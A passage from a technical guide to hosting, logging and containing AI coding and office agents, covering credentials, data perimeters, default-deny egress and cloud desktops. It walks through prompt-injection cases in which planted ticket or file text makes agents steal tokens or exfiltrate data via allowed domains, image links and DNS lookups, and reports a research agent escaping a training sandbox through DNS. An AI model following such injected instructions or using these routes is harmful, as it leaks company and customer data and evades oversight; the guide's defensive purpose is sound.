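Solo.io, a cloud software company, announced agentdesktop on 3 September. According to Solo.io's *Introducing agentdesktop*, the product lists the AI tools on each machine and collects session and tool-use activity. It also gives each tool a short-lived credential that identifies the user, the device and the tool. Each tool sends its model requests through a company gateway, which can record the user, device and tool for each request.

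The credential identifies the user and device fairly reliably, because it depends on a company login and a key that stays on the device. The tool's name is less reliable, because another program running under the same user account could request a credential with a different approved name. The gateway doesn't automatically carry traffic to MCP servers, so its log can omit what an agent did through them.

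Agentdesktop is meant to be open source, but its code wasn't yet available on 8 September, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) noted in *Solo.io Pushes Agentic AI Governance to the Desktop with Open-Source agentdesktop*. Together with Claude Code's own export, these products weaken the claim that a company has to move agents off laptops to see what they do. But the products are new, and most information about them comes from their vendors.

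### What a central fleet adds

The first advantage of a central fleet is that every session can send the same records to the same place. As with sandbox settings, an engineer only has to turn on logging once, in the image.

A company can also keep its records out of the agent's reach. Coder executive Josh Epstein argues that controls must sit in a layer that agents can't touch (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*). Coder sells such a layer, but the argument is sound for logs, because an attacker who controls a session can delete its transcript but not the company firewall's record of its connections. Traffic from a laptop on hotel wifi may never pass through that firewall.

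Central hosting doesn't protect every log in this way. Claude Code's events come from the harness, which runs under the same account as the agent's commands, so malicious code could stop the harness and prevent it from sending later events. Events that have already reached the log system are safe.

Strong isolation also makes monitoring harder. Software on the host can monitor programs in containers, but it can't easily observe programs inside a virtual machine. The company has to install a monitor in each virtual machine, with privileges that the session doesn't have.

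Attribution improves if each session has its own credential, because the company's credential service can record which session received which token and who started that session. According to Anthropic, its runner has an optional setting that signs each commit with the session's credentials and names the person who started the session as co-author. Claude also has standing instructions to add a link to the session.

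The signature is better evidence than the co-author line, which anyone can type into a commit. But it shows only that the commit came through a session, and malicious code running in that session could probably get its own commits signed.

Some sessions' events don't identify the user. For example, if Claude Code reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock, the events lack the developer's email address unless the company adds it. Events from Claude Tag sessions don't identify the user either, so the investigator has to check the Slack thread to see who made the request.

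A central fleet can also preserve a session's disk for investigators, but this conflicts with the advice to destroy each machine after use. The company can resolve this with a script that copies the transcript, logs and changed files to protected storage when the session ends, although the script won't run if the host kills the runner too early. A laptop keeps its disk by default, so a week later it may hold more evidence than a fleet without such a script.

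The company's network logs also miss some of what a session does. Anthropic makes connector calls from its own servers, so the logs don't show which service the agent used. With Anthropic's optional GitHub proxy, they show a connection to Anthropic instead of GitHub.

### A leaked token at 14:05

Suppose a developer asks an agent at 13:20 to fix auth.ts and follow the notes in a ticket. An attacker has added a line to the ticket telling the agent to install a helper package. The agent installs it at 13:31, and a minute later the package's hidden script sends the session's GitHub token to the attacker. At 14:05 someone finds the token on a public website.

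In either setting, the security team should cancel the token at once, then find out how it leaked and what else the attacker took.

On a fleet that logs well, the investigation could go like this:

1. The credential service has stored a fingerprint of every token it issues. The leaked token matches one session, and the record names the developer who started it.
2. The tool-call log for that session shows the agent installing the package at 13:31.
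3. Process events show the package's script reading the token. The network log shows a connection at 13:32 to an address that no earlier session had contacted.
4. The transcript contains the ticket, including the planted line, so the investigator can see that the developer never asked for the package.
5. A search for the package and the address across all sessions shows whether the same thing happened to anyone else.

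The company's records still have gaps. The agent read the ticket through a connector, so the company's network log has no record of that step. The company destroyed the machine when the session ended, so unless a script saved the transcript, Anthropic has the fullest copy. The connection was encrypted, so the network log shows how much data left but not whether it included more than the token.

On a laptop, the leaked token is probably one the developer created months ago. Git, the code editor and every agent session since then have used it. It immediately identifies the developer but not the session, or even whether an agent was involved. A browser extension or a package the developer installed by hand could have stolen it.

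If the laptop has endpoint software and sends detailed agent logs, the investigator can still find the package, the script and the connection. The transcript should still be on the disk, because Claude Code keeps it for 30 days by default. But the script ran with the developer's permissions, so it could have changed or deleted the transcript. Without the agent logs, the investigator depends on GitHub's records and whatever is left on the disk, and may never learn how the token got out.

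In this example, good logging matters more than where the agent runs. The fleet's main advantage is that each session has its own token, and a company could issue such tokens to agents on laptops too. This is easier on the fleet because the company's scripts already start every session.

The attacker also had the token for 33 minutes before anyone noticed, even though the logs had recorded the theft at 13:32. Claude Code supplies only the raw events, so the company has to write the rules that turn them into alerts and pay someone to respond.

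The available measurements don't show whether centralisation improves detection. Sophos studied alerts on customers' machines, while Bao and colleagues and Cui and colleagues tested tools on Linux. None of them compared how often, or how quickly, security teams catch hijacked sessions on laptops and on a central fleet. The claim that centralisation improves detection therefore rests on reasoning about the records.

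### Agents that never reach the fleet

The control plane lists only the sessions that employees send to it. A developer who finds the company's service slow can install another agent on the laptop and sign in with a personal account. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* warns that employees already do this on work machines. Palo Alto Networks sells a tool to detect such agents, and its warning includes no figure for how common they are.

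Agent sessions that employees run on personal accounts don't appear in the company's tool-call logs, and the company has no right to ask the vendor for the transcripts. These sessions may also be the riskiest, because nobody has checked the agent's settings. A dashboard that shows only company-run sessions can make them easier to overlook.

DNS logs can show a laptop contacting an unfamiliar AI provider. They are less useful when an employee uses a personal account with an approved provider, because traffic from personal and company accounts may go to the same addresses. A company that moves agent sessions to its own infrastructure therefore still needs an inventory of its laptops, and may want to block unapproved agents through Intune.

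Security teams can have incomplete records of approved agents too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can export records of tool and connector calls, the files it read or changed, and whether a person approved each action, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*. But Anthropic notes in its monitoring guide that the export contains only metadata for sessions that employees start on the web or in the mobile app. Companies on the Enterprise plan can request full transcripts from Anthropic.

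### Secrets and employees' words

Transcripts copy whatever the agent read, so collecting thousands of them in one log system gives an attacker a single place to find passwords, customers' addresses and unreleased contracts. Automatic filters can remove secrets in familiar formats, but they won't recognise every confidential sentence.

Transcripts also record what employees wrote. Someone might ask an agent to soften an email to a difficult manager, or to rearrange meetings around a hospital appointment. A security team reading transcripts to trace a leaked token would see these requests, and a manager might want to use the same records to judge performance.

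Claude Code's export hides prompts and tool arguments until an administrator enables them, while Cowork's includes full details by default, according to Niemi, who writes for the search and logging company Elastic. Anthropic's guide to Cowork describes a setting that controls how much content the export includes. Whatever the setting, the export contains email addresses and the paths of connected folders, and a folder's name can reveal a confidential project.

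The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to these records because they contain personal data. The company needs a lawful reason to collect them and can't keep them longer than that reason requires. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour. These duties still apply when sessions move to company machines, and collecting more text makes them harder to meet.

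A reasonable compromise is to keep the events without their text for, say, a year and full transcripts for a much shorter time. However, if a company deletes transcripts after 30 days and discovers a theft on day 40, it will know which commands ran but may not know what prompted them. The company can restrict access to the transcripts to a few investigators and log each time they open one. It should also find out how long the vendor keeps its own copy, since deleting the company's copy doesn't delete the vendor's.

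## Controlling where company data can go

When an attacker stole the session's GitHub token at 13:32, the network log recorded the connection but nothing blocked it. A company that runs the machines can also decide which connections its agent sessions may make. It can use its cloud provider's access rules to restrict access to its stored data and a firewall to restrict other traffic. Both are easier to apply to a server than to a laptop, but data can still leave through services the company has approved.

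### The data perimeter

A *data perimeter* is a set of rules under which only trusted identities, on expected networks, can reach trusted resources. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud, defines the three terms:

- *Trusted identities* are the users and roles in the company's own AWS accounts, and AWS services acting for the company. A role is a set of permissions that a program, such as an agent session, can take on.
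- *Trusted resources* are the storage, databases and other resources that belong to those accounts or to AWS services acting for the company.
- *Expected networks* are the company's data centres, its private networks in AWS, and the networks of AWS services acting for it.

A company can extend the definitions, for example to include a business partner. AWS's *Perimeter overview* expresses the rule as a formula:

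Access in the perimeter ⇒ trusted identity ∧ trusted resource ∧ expected network

The sign ∧ means "and", so a request that fails any of the three conditions should get no access. The arrow points only one way because a request that meets all three still needs an ordinary permission.

Suppose a company keeps its customer files in a *bucket*, a storage area in Amazon's cloud. An agent session on a company host has a session credential that can read the bucket. A complete perimeter would treat these requests as follows:

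| Request | Identity | Resource | Network | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The session reads the customer bucket | Trusted | Trusted | Expected | Allowed, because the session also has permission to read it |
| A thief uses the stolen session credential at home to read the bucket | Trusted | Trusted | Unexpected | Refused |
| The session copies a customer file to an attacker's bucket | Trusted | Untrusted | Expected | Refused |
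| A program in the session copies the file to the attacker's bucket, using the attacker's own AWS key | Untrusted | Untrusted | Expected | Refused |
| An employee reads the customer bucket over hotel wifi | Trusted | Trusted | Unexpected | Refused |

Administrators set up these refusals with three kinds of policy. A service control policy limits what the company's own identities can do. A resource control policy limits who can use the company's resources, and from where. An endpoint policy applies to every request that passes through a particular *private endpoint*, a direct connection between the company's network and an AWS service.

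Only the endpoint policy can block the attacker's own key, because the key and the destination bucket both belong to the attacker and the company's other policies don't apply to them. The endpoint policy has to name the company's organisation. AWS warns about the easy mistake of checking only whether the identity and the resource belong to the same organisation, since the attacker's key and bucket would pass that check.

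The perimeter is a coarse control that treats all of the company's identities as trusted, so it wouldn't prevent a session with an overly broad role from reading the payroll bucket. AWS says companies still need narrow permissions for each identity.

The policy on a private AWS endpoint covers only requests sent to AWS through that endpoint. If a session uploads a customer file to an ordinary website, no AWS policy applies. A program that reached AWS over the open internet would also avoid the endpoint's policy. The company needs a firewall for both cases.

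### Fixed servers and roaming laptops

The employee on hotel wifi would have to connect through the company's virtual private network (VPN) so that the request came from an expected network. Because a server stays in one place, engineers can describe its network in a policy once, give it private endpoints for the AWS services it uses, and send the rest of its traffic through one firewall.

An agent repairing a program may need to reach only the model, the code host, a package registry and a test database. If it runs on its own machine, the company can allow only those destinations without disrupting employees' other work. A company could also make every laptop send all its traffic through the company network, but the firewall would have to allow most of the internet, because employees also use their laptops to search the web, visit suppliers' sites and book trains.

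A company can get some of this control without running the machines. Cursor's *Governed Cloud Agents for private code and internal services* describes private connections to customers' networks and lists of allowed outside domains, which customers can set by user, team or environment. Cursor says this keeps code inside the customer's perimeter even though Cursor operates the hosts. This fits AWS's definition of a perimeter only if the customer counts Cursor's machines as an expected network. AWS allows for trusted partners' networks, but including another firm's computers in the perimeter gives the company less control.

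### Default-deny egress

*Egress* is network traffic leaving a machine or network. Under *default-deny egress*, the firewall blocks every destination that the company hasn't expressly allowed.

Anthropic tells companies that host Claude Code sessions to limit outgoing traffic to the hosts the product requires, the company's code host and the internal services that sessions need. It warns that "the product can't verify or enforce this", so the company has to enforce the limits at its own network boundary. Claude Code works the same without them, so a company that never set them might not notice. By default, the agent can also run shell commands in these sessions without approval, so it may open a connection before anyone knows about it.

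Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the IP allowlisting setting in Claude accounts to control their runners' traffic, although its name suggests such a firewall. A company that uses the setting still has to add its runners' addresses so that the runners can connect to Anthropic.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a strict design for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers. An agent can contact only the service that looks up internet names, an internal gateway and a few named outside hosts, typically just the model's. The sandboxes that run its code usually have no internet access. If a task needs the internet, a person has to approve the access, and the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it. The rules have to identify outside hosts by name because their IP addresses often change. Kubernetes' basic network rules can identify these hosts only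 by address, so the design needs extra software.

Default-deny egress is valuable mainly because it works even when an attacker has completely fooled the agent. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher sent an employee a harmless-looking prompt to paste into Claude Code. Its steps included a hidden request to read the employee's Amazon credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. The request seemed to come from the user, so Anthropic's defences in the model had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network and file access would stop such an attack.

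*Silent Egress* (2026) tested defences against injected instructions and found that a network rule allowing only listed domains blocked every attempt to reach the attacker's server. More than half of the attacks succeeded against defences written into the prompt, even when two were combined. But the attacker's server was clearly outside the list in these tests, and *Silent Egress* warns that attackers who adapt may find other channels.

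### Allowed destinations that outsiders can read

Limiting a session to approved destinations keeps company data in only if no outsider can read what the session sends to them. GitHub.com fails this test, as it does with the laptop sandboxes, because anyone can have an account there. A package registry or a model service can fail it too, because a filter that checks only the destination's name can't distinguish the company's account from an attacker's.

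Anthropic's own address has caused this problem twice. In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, showed how an attacker could take data from Claude's code-running tool. By default the tool could contact only a short list of sites, mostly sources of software packages, but the list included api.anthropic.com. An injected instruction could make Claude upload a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account.

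The researcher reported this on 25 October and proposed restricting the tool to the logged-in user's account. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope. On 30 October it said this had been a mistake and that it does accept reports of such flaws.

In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, as Willison reported. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude used that key to upload other files from the folder. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to that destination to work.

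Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside its virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's program. Anthropic now describes an entry on the list as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. Allowing api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could reach the model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

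Lists also go out of date. Salesforce's AgentForce, an agent for sales and customer service, could display images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Security researchers registered it and showed in September 2025 that an injected instruction could send them the email addresses of sales leads. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on the links its agent produces.

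Blocking uploads but allowing downloads can still let data leak, because a download request can carry data in its web address. Willison describes a flaw in the email assistant Superhuman, which could load images from a Google domain. Google's online forms use the same domain and can store data from such a request, so an injected instruction could make Superhuman send the contents of private emails to an attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed the flaw.

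A vendor's default allowlist can also be unsafe. In November 2025, the default browser allowlist in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site built to record incoming requests. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* recommends assessing each domain before adding it. It helps to ask whether a stranger could open an account there and read what the agent sends.

### A customer file under three sets of rules

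Suppose a developer asks an agent on a company host to find out why an import program rejects a file containing the names and addresses of 5,000 customers. The agent also reads a ticket in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the file outside the company.

With open egress, the instruction gives the address of the attacker's website, and the agent uploads the file there. The fresh machine and the narrow session credential don't prevent this, because the session needs access to the file for its task.

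**An allowlist of hosts** lets sessions connect only to api.anthropic.com, github.com and the company's internal package registry, so the upload to the attacker's website fails. But an attacker who expects the list can open an account, perhaps a free one, with one of the allowed services and include the account's key in the instruction. The firewall checks the name of the service and lets the upload through.

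**An allowlist that also restricts accounts.** The company can't remove api.anthropic.com from the list, because the runner needs it. But it can limit which accounts work from its network, using the method in Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*. A proxy on the company's network adds a line naming the allowed organisations to each request for Claude. Anthropic refuses requests from any other organisation's account, including those made with an API key, so the upload to the attacker's account fails.

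The proxy has to overwrite any such line already in the request. If it added one only when none existed, a program in the session could first insert a line naming the attacker's organisation.

For GitHub, the company can use Anthropic's optional proxy. It works only for the repositories that belong to the session, so the agent can't use it to push the file to an attacker's repository. The company can then remove github.com from the session's list.

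The session can still write to the company's own accounts. The planted instruction could be for the agent to include the customer records in a proposed code change to a repository that an outside contractor can read. The host and the account are both approved, so neither rule blocks the change. Anthropic also receives whatever the agent reads from the file, as it does in any such session.

### Routes that network rules miss

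Anyone can read a proposed code change in a public repository, and a chat channel may include people from a customer or supplier. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents need filters inside applications as well as on the network, because the same messaging server can serve both trusted and hostile contacts. For the import job, the company could let the session write only to repositories and channels that have no outside members.

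Work that the agent hands back can also run on another machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that an agent can change the files that control automatic builds, and those builds may run as soon as the agent pushes its work. The build then runs under the build runner's network rules. If those rules allow access to the open internet, planted code can send out data that the session's firewall would have blocked. The company should require approval for changes to the build files and restrict the build runners' outbound traffic as strictly as the session's.

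Data can leak even after the agent has finished. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without asking for approval. An injected instruction could make it write a message containing images from an outside site. When the user opened the message, the requests for those images could send that site links to the user's files. A firewall around the agent's machine wouldn't have blocked those requests if they came from the user's computer.

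The firewall also doesn't cover connectors, because Anthropic calls them from its own servers. Even if a company blocked every Slack address at its firewall, the agent could still post a customer's details in a Slack channel.

Administrators can block these connectors in Claude Code's policy settings. If they set a list of approved MCP servers, Anthropic's connectors are also blocked unless the list includes them. For tools whose traffic has to stay inside the network, Anthropic recommends running an equivalent MCP server on the runner. The company's firewall then applies to the tool's traffic, but the company has to maintain the server and manage its credentials.

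*Name lookups* can carry data out even when the firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow. Before a program contacts a website, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The name server may pass the question on to a server that the owner of the name controls, so a message written into the name can reach that owner. According to *Tracekit Box*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a research agent had used this route to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. No attacker was involved. The sandbox's network filter didn't cover name lookups.

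Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* demonstrated a similar leak of stored secrets in 2025. Claude Code could run certain network commands without approval, and the researcher proposed that it ask the user first. On a company host, engineers can configure the name server to answer only for approved names. They can't easily do this on a laptop, because the employee's browser looks up new names all day.

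### What tighter control costs

Restricting accounts requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The proxy can read every prompt and credential, so it is an attractive target for attackers. The company also has to configure each runner to trust the proxy's certificate, and Git needs a separate setting for this. If the proxy buffers Anthropic's responses instead of passing them on as they arrive, Claude never answers the user's first message.

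Anthropic found that the standard isolation software in its products held up well, and that the failure in Cowork was in the proxy it had built itself. A company with less experience should therefore be wary of writing its own proxy. Several established proxy products already support Anthropic's account restriction.

Anthropic offers the restriction to Enterprise customers and to organisations that use its developer console, but not to customers on the cheaper Team plan, who can also host Claude Code sessions. Anthropic's guide covers logins through the web and the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens, but it doesn't mention runners. A company should test a complete session, and an upload with another organisation's key, before it relies on the restriction.

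Other services need their own restrictions. According to Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), Microsoft's documentation lists ChatGPT, GitHub and Claude as supporting this method. If a service doesn't support it, the company can block the service or keep an internal copy of what its agents need. In Coder's bank example, the agent can contact only the bank's own code host and package store. This removes the public services from the list, but the workspace still connects to Cursor's cloud, where the harness runs.

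Account restrictions can also work on laptops. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for government customers, explains that the restriction applies only to traffic that passes through the organisation's proxy. This favours a server with one route to the internet. However, dope.security's *Blocking Personal Claude Accounts* advertises software that applies the same restriction on the laptop, even at home or on a phone hotspot. If it works as advertised, it removes much of the server's advantage for this one control. But an attacker who gains administrator rights on the laptop may be able to turn the software off, whereas code in a server session can't turn off a proxy on a separate machine.

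If the company sends model requests through its own cloud account, it can use a private endpoint where the provider offers one, and on AWS an endpoint policy can then refuse keys from other organisations. But self-hosted Claude Code still needs api.anthropic.com for its control plane, so the company also has to restrict which accounts can be used there. It can block that address only if it uses a product that lets it run the control plane as well, such as the fully self-hosted version of Managed Agents.

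Narrow access also makes some tasks fail. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) calls fixed lists impractical for agents that search many outside sources, because these agents are useful for their broad searches. When a coding agent uses Anthropic's GitHub proxy, an installation can fail if it needs a private package from a repository the developer didn't add to the session.

When a task fails, engineers will want to add another domain, and the list can get very long. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a policy it classes as high security, with a fixed list of 205 domains and no additions for particular tasks. At ten minutes per domain, a company would need more than 34 hours to check whether outsiders can read what an agent sends to each one.

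A company can avoid some of this work by separating sessions that handle sensitive data from sessions that need the web. The import job could run with the real customer file and almost no outside access. If the agent needs to search for help with an error message, another session could do that with an invented file in the same format. Since Claude Code doesn't restrict who can use each environment, the company has to keep real customer files out of reach of the environment with web access.

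## Cloud desktops and remote agents for office workers

Even routine office tasks expose sensitive material, and a company can't protect it by keeping real data out of the session. A developer can have an agent repair an import program using an invented customer file, but an office worker who wants an agent to answer a complaint has to give it the real complaint, and probably the customer's account history too.

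### Why office work is harder to contain

Connectors also can't reach some office programs. A connector normally needs an *application programming interface* (API), a set of commands that a program offers to other software, and many finance, insurance and hospital systems can be used only through their screens. IT168's *Amazon WorkSpaces for Agents现已正式可用* (2026) relays AWS's argument, which cites a McKinsey figure that 70% of the software in Fortune 500 companies is more than 20 years old. An old program may still have an API, though, and AWS sells a product for this problem. Microsoft, which also sells one, says in *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) that critical work still happens in applications that often have no API.

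An agent can operate such a program through its screen. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a place to click or text to type, and software on the desktop performs the action and takes another screenshot. The agent also needs a login, often the employee's own.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to enter 40 supplier invoices from a mailbox into an old finance program. An attacker has planted an instruction in one invoice to change a supplier's bank details. Running the agent on a fresh machine would keep it away from the clerk's other files but wouldn't stop the fraud, because the attacker needs only the mailbox and the finance program, and the agent must have both to do its job. A colleague might not catch the fraud either. A coding agent's work waits as a proposed change until someone approves it, but new bank details may take effect as soon as the agent clicks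 "save".

### An agent in each employee's cloud desktop

A *cloud desktop* is a full desktop computer that runs in a data centre and that people use over the network. Amazon's version, WorkSpaces, is best known as a service for contractors, contact centres and remote workers (Kerravala 2026, *AWS re:Invent 2026*). AWS now offers two ways to use WorkSpaces with agents.

The newer one, in public preview since 29 November 2026, puts an agent inside each employee's desktop. For each role, administrators choose which models and outside tools, such as GitHub or Asana, the agent may use. They can also turn company standards into *skills*, which are instructions the agent can reuse. A company might give its accounts clerks a cheap model and a skill that explains its invoice rules, and give its developers a stronger model and access to GitHub.

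The agent runs in a sandbox, and its model requests go through Amazon Bedrock in the customer's own AWS account. AWS already runs the desktop, so the company doesn't have to send those requests to a separate model supplier. GitHub or Asana would still receive whatever the agent writes there.

This design moves the agent off the laptop but keeps it on the same machine as the employee's work. If the clerk does everything on the cloud desktop, the desktop will end up with the same downloaded contracts and signed-in websites that a laptop would. The sandbox and role settings then have to keep the agent away from them, much as a sandbox would on a laptop.

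These settings may be easier to get around than administrators expect. TechRepublic's *AWS Puts AI Agents Inside WorkSpaces, but IT Sets the Rules* (2026) warns that "a change in sign-in settings can bypass key protections". It adds that the limits on models, files and tools depend on how the company configures the agent.

Before a rollout, a security team should ask AWS to identify the exact setting and who can change it. It can also sign in by every method available to employees and, each time, ask the agent to use a forbidden model, folder and tool. Until every attempt is blocked, the company should rely on file permissions and firewall rules for protection and treat the role settings as a convenience.

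### A separate desktop for each agent

WorkSpaces for AI agents, generally available since 30 June 2026, gives the agent its own desktop. The company can install the finance program there and leave out the clerk's documents and browser. Such a desktop is much closer to the single-purpose machines that suit coding sessions.

AWS supplies the desktop, and the customer supplies the agent and the model, according to *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents FAQs*. The agent connects to an AWS-run MCP server with tools for clicking, typing, scrolling and taking screenshots.

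The harness can therefore run somewhere else. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor receives a screenshot of the finance program at every step, including anything else on the screen. If an employee runs the harness on a laptop, the screenshots go to that laptop. A company that wants to keep them on infrastructure it controls has to check where both the harness and the model run.

Working through screenshots is slow and error-prone, so AWS also lets agents call tools on the desktop directly. AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* calls this *tool forwarding* and gives a sample configuration that includes a tool for files in a Documents folder. Forwarded tools run with the desktop user's permissions. An administrator has to turn the feature on and should review each tool as carefully as a new connector, because a file tool can read documents that the agent never opens on screen.

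### Signing in as the employee or as the agent

In November 2026 AWS added *on-behalf-of sign-in*, which lets an agent use the desktop as a particular employee. The agent gets that employee's directory identity, permissions and Group Policy (the settings that Windows administrators apply to groups of users or computers).

According to the Korean news report *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다* (최, 2026), the company's identity service authenticates the employee and the agent separately, and the activity record includes both. The agent gets temporary credentials for each session instead of using the employee's password, and the company can set which desktops each agent may use.

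This answers one of the investigator's questions: who the agent was acting for. The finance program's log may be less clear. If the program identifies people by their Windows login, it will probably record that the clerk changed the bank details, and someone will have to compare the log's timestamps with AWS's record to find out that an agent did it.

The other option is a separate *agent identity*, an account with its own rights. Techstrong IT reported that when AWS first previewed agents on WorkSpaces, its spokespeople called a distinct identity for each agent a best practice because it makes logs easier to audit.

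A separate identity could also be much safer for the invoice job. The company could create an account that can enter draft invoices but can't edit suppliers. The planted instruction to change the bank details would then fail, although an attacker might still get a false invoice into the drafts. With on-behalf-of sign-in, the agent can change the bank details if the clerk can.

Giving agents separate identities takes more work. Someone has to decide what each identity may do, and an old finance program may not have a role that allows entering invoices but not editing suppliers. The agent's account also needs access to the invoices, perhaps through a shared mailbox. Microsoft has separate licensing rules for software that uses Microsoft 365 unattended.

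Letting the agent act as the employee makes more sense for personal work, such as clearing one person's inbox, where access rights are already tied to that person. A separate identity for the agent is worth the extra effort for repetitive jobs, such as handling invoices, where the company can say in advance what the agent needs.

### Session replay

AWS's session replay, in public preview, records what an agent did on its desktop. It takes a screenshot just before each action, turns the screenshots into a video, and adds an AI-written summary and an HTML report. 최 reports that these go to a storage bucket the customer chooses, where the security team can review them.

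According to Kerravala, AWS compares this to managers' oversight of their staff. It goes further than that, because most companies don't record their clerks' screens. In the invoice case, the replay could show the planted line on the screen a moment before the agent opened the supplier's record, and an investigator would then know whose instruction the agent had followed.

The replay won't show everything, because a forwarded tool can read a file without opening a window, and the pictures may not change while it works. The replay will also be long. If each of the 40 invoices takes 15 actions, it will contain 600 pictures. Most reviewers will read the summary instead, but the pictures are better evidence because a model that summarises a session can miss the one step that mattered.

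A company that stores replays in its own storage controls how long it keeps them and who can watch them. But the replays are another collection of confidential material, and because they are images of mailboxes and payroll screens, they are harder to search for secrets than text.

The company should also protect session replays from the agent. The screenshot feature that preceded session replay uploaded images with the agent's own credentials, according to AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*. An agent with permission to upload could overwrite earlier screenshots unless the storage bucket kept old versions. A company that still uses the screenshot feature should turn on versioning for the bucket, and one that uses session replay should check which credentials session replay needs.

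### Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents

Microsoft's equivalent, Windows 365 for Agents, became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026. Each agent has its own user account. According to Microsoft, the agent checks out a cloud desktop, called a Cloud PC, signs in and does its task, while administrators manage its permissions through another product, Agent 365. Companies can build these agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and a preview for its Foundry platform is due early in 2027.

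The most important difference from on-behalf-of sign-in is that the agent has its own account, so the company can give it fewer rights than any employee has. A preview feature lets these accounts access applications in the company's own data centre. This is useful for a company with an old finance program on its premises, but it also lets a misled agent reach systems it previously could not.

Microsoft is also testing persistent Cloud PCs with selected customers for agents that handle long-running business processes. An agent on a persistent desktop doesn't have to set everything up again, but the desktop can also preserve whatever an attacker left behind, as a reused disk can on a coding host.

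Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) describes the architecture as "hosted on behalf of" the customer. The customer sets the policies, and Microsoft runs the machines. AWS likewise manages the WorkSpaces service. Both services give a customer much more control than an ordinary vendor-hosted session does, but less than it has over servers it builds and patches itself.

### What an agent inherits from a managed desktop

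AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) says that agents "inherit the same identity controls, network isolation, and compliance boundaries as human users". Kerravala agrees that an agent in a managed desktop inherits the company's existing controls. This is the main security argument for cloud desktops, but it is misleading for some of those controls.

| Existing control | What happens when an agent uses the desktop |
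|---|---|
| Company login and Group Policy | They apply if the company has joined the desktops to its directory |
| File and application permissions | They apply, including any rights that the task doesn't need |
| Network rules | They apply to the desktop, but not to a harness that runs elsewhere |
| Activity log | It records sessions, but the company must turn on the recording of individual tool calls |
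| Ban on copying files off the desktop | It may still apply, but screenshots leave the desktop anyway |
| Limit on each payment | It applies, but the total can grow much faster |
| Approval by two people | It works only if two people actually look |

The first row depends on whether a WorkSpaces agent uses a desktop inside or outside the company's directory, a choice that a company could easily miss. Desktops inside the directory require the company's sign-in system and a certificate. On a desktop outside it, the agent opens its session with a web address that the company generates and signs its requests with an AWS credential. This authenticates the agent but doesn't give it the employee's directory permissions.

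The ban on copying files changes more than any other control when an agent uses the desktop. Companies have long used cloud desktops to let contractors see confidential data without taking it home, by blocking the clipboard and file transfers. A contractor could still photograph the screen, but only slowly and at some risk of being caught. An agent takes screenshots as part of its normal work and sends them to its harness. The screenshots stay inside the company's boundary only if the harness and model both run there.

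Other controls rely on the user working at human speed. An AWS agent can type up to 10,000 characters with one request. A person typing 200 characters a minute would need 50 minutes.

Suppose a company lets each customer service clerk approve refunds of up to $200 without a manager. A clerk who handles 60 refunds a day can give away at most $12,000, which the company may consider an acceptable risk. An agent that approves one every ten seconds could issue 2,880 in an eight-hour day, worth up to $576,000, with each refund still within the limit. The company also needs a daily limit on each agent's total refunds, preferably set in the refund system, where the agent can't change it.

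AWS lets an operator watch a session live and revoke the agent's access during it. This could stop the refunds early, but if the operator took two minutes to notice the problem, the agent would already have issued 12 refunds. Nobody can watch twenty such sessions at once, so the company also needs automatic limits.

A rule that two people must approve a payment can fail without any technical fault. If the clerk's agent submits a payment and the manager's agent approves it, both agents may have read the same planted invoice, but the finance program records two authorised users. A company that relies on this rule should require a person to approve the payment from a login that no agent can use.

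People usually sign out when they finish work, but when an AWS agent disconnects, its desktop keeps running by default until a timeout expires. Administrators should set a short timeout or have the agent's software close the session immediately.

Managed desktops give agents a good starting set of permissions and records, but the company still has to check whether each of its business rules worked only because people are slow, get tired or notice when something looks odd.

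### Claude Cowork's move to Anthropic's cloud

Anthropic has also been moving its office agent, Claude Cowork, off the laptop, but to Anthropic's infrastructure rather than the customer's. The older design runs on the employee's computer and uses a virtual machine for code. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, quotes Rieseberg, an Anthropic employee, on the reasons for the change. Rieseberg said users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and disliked that work stopped when they closed the laptop. These reasons were practical, although Anthropic had added the virtual machine partly for security.

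The virtual machine runs only shell commands and code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says the agent's harness runs directly on the laptop, where it reads and changes files in folders the employee has connected. A permission check in the application, rather than the virtual machine, protects those files.

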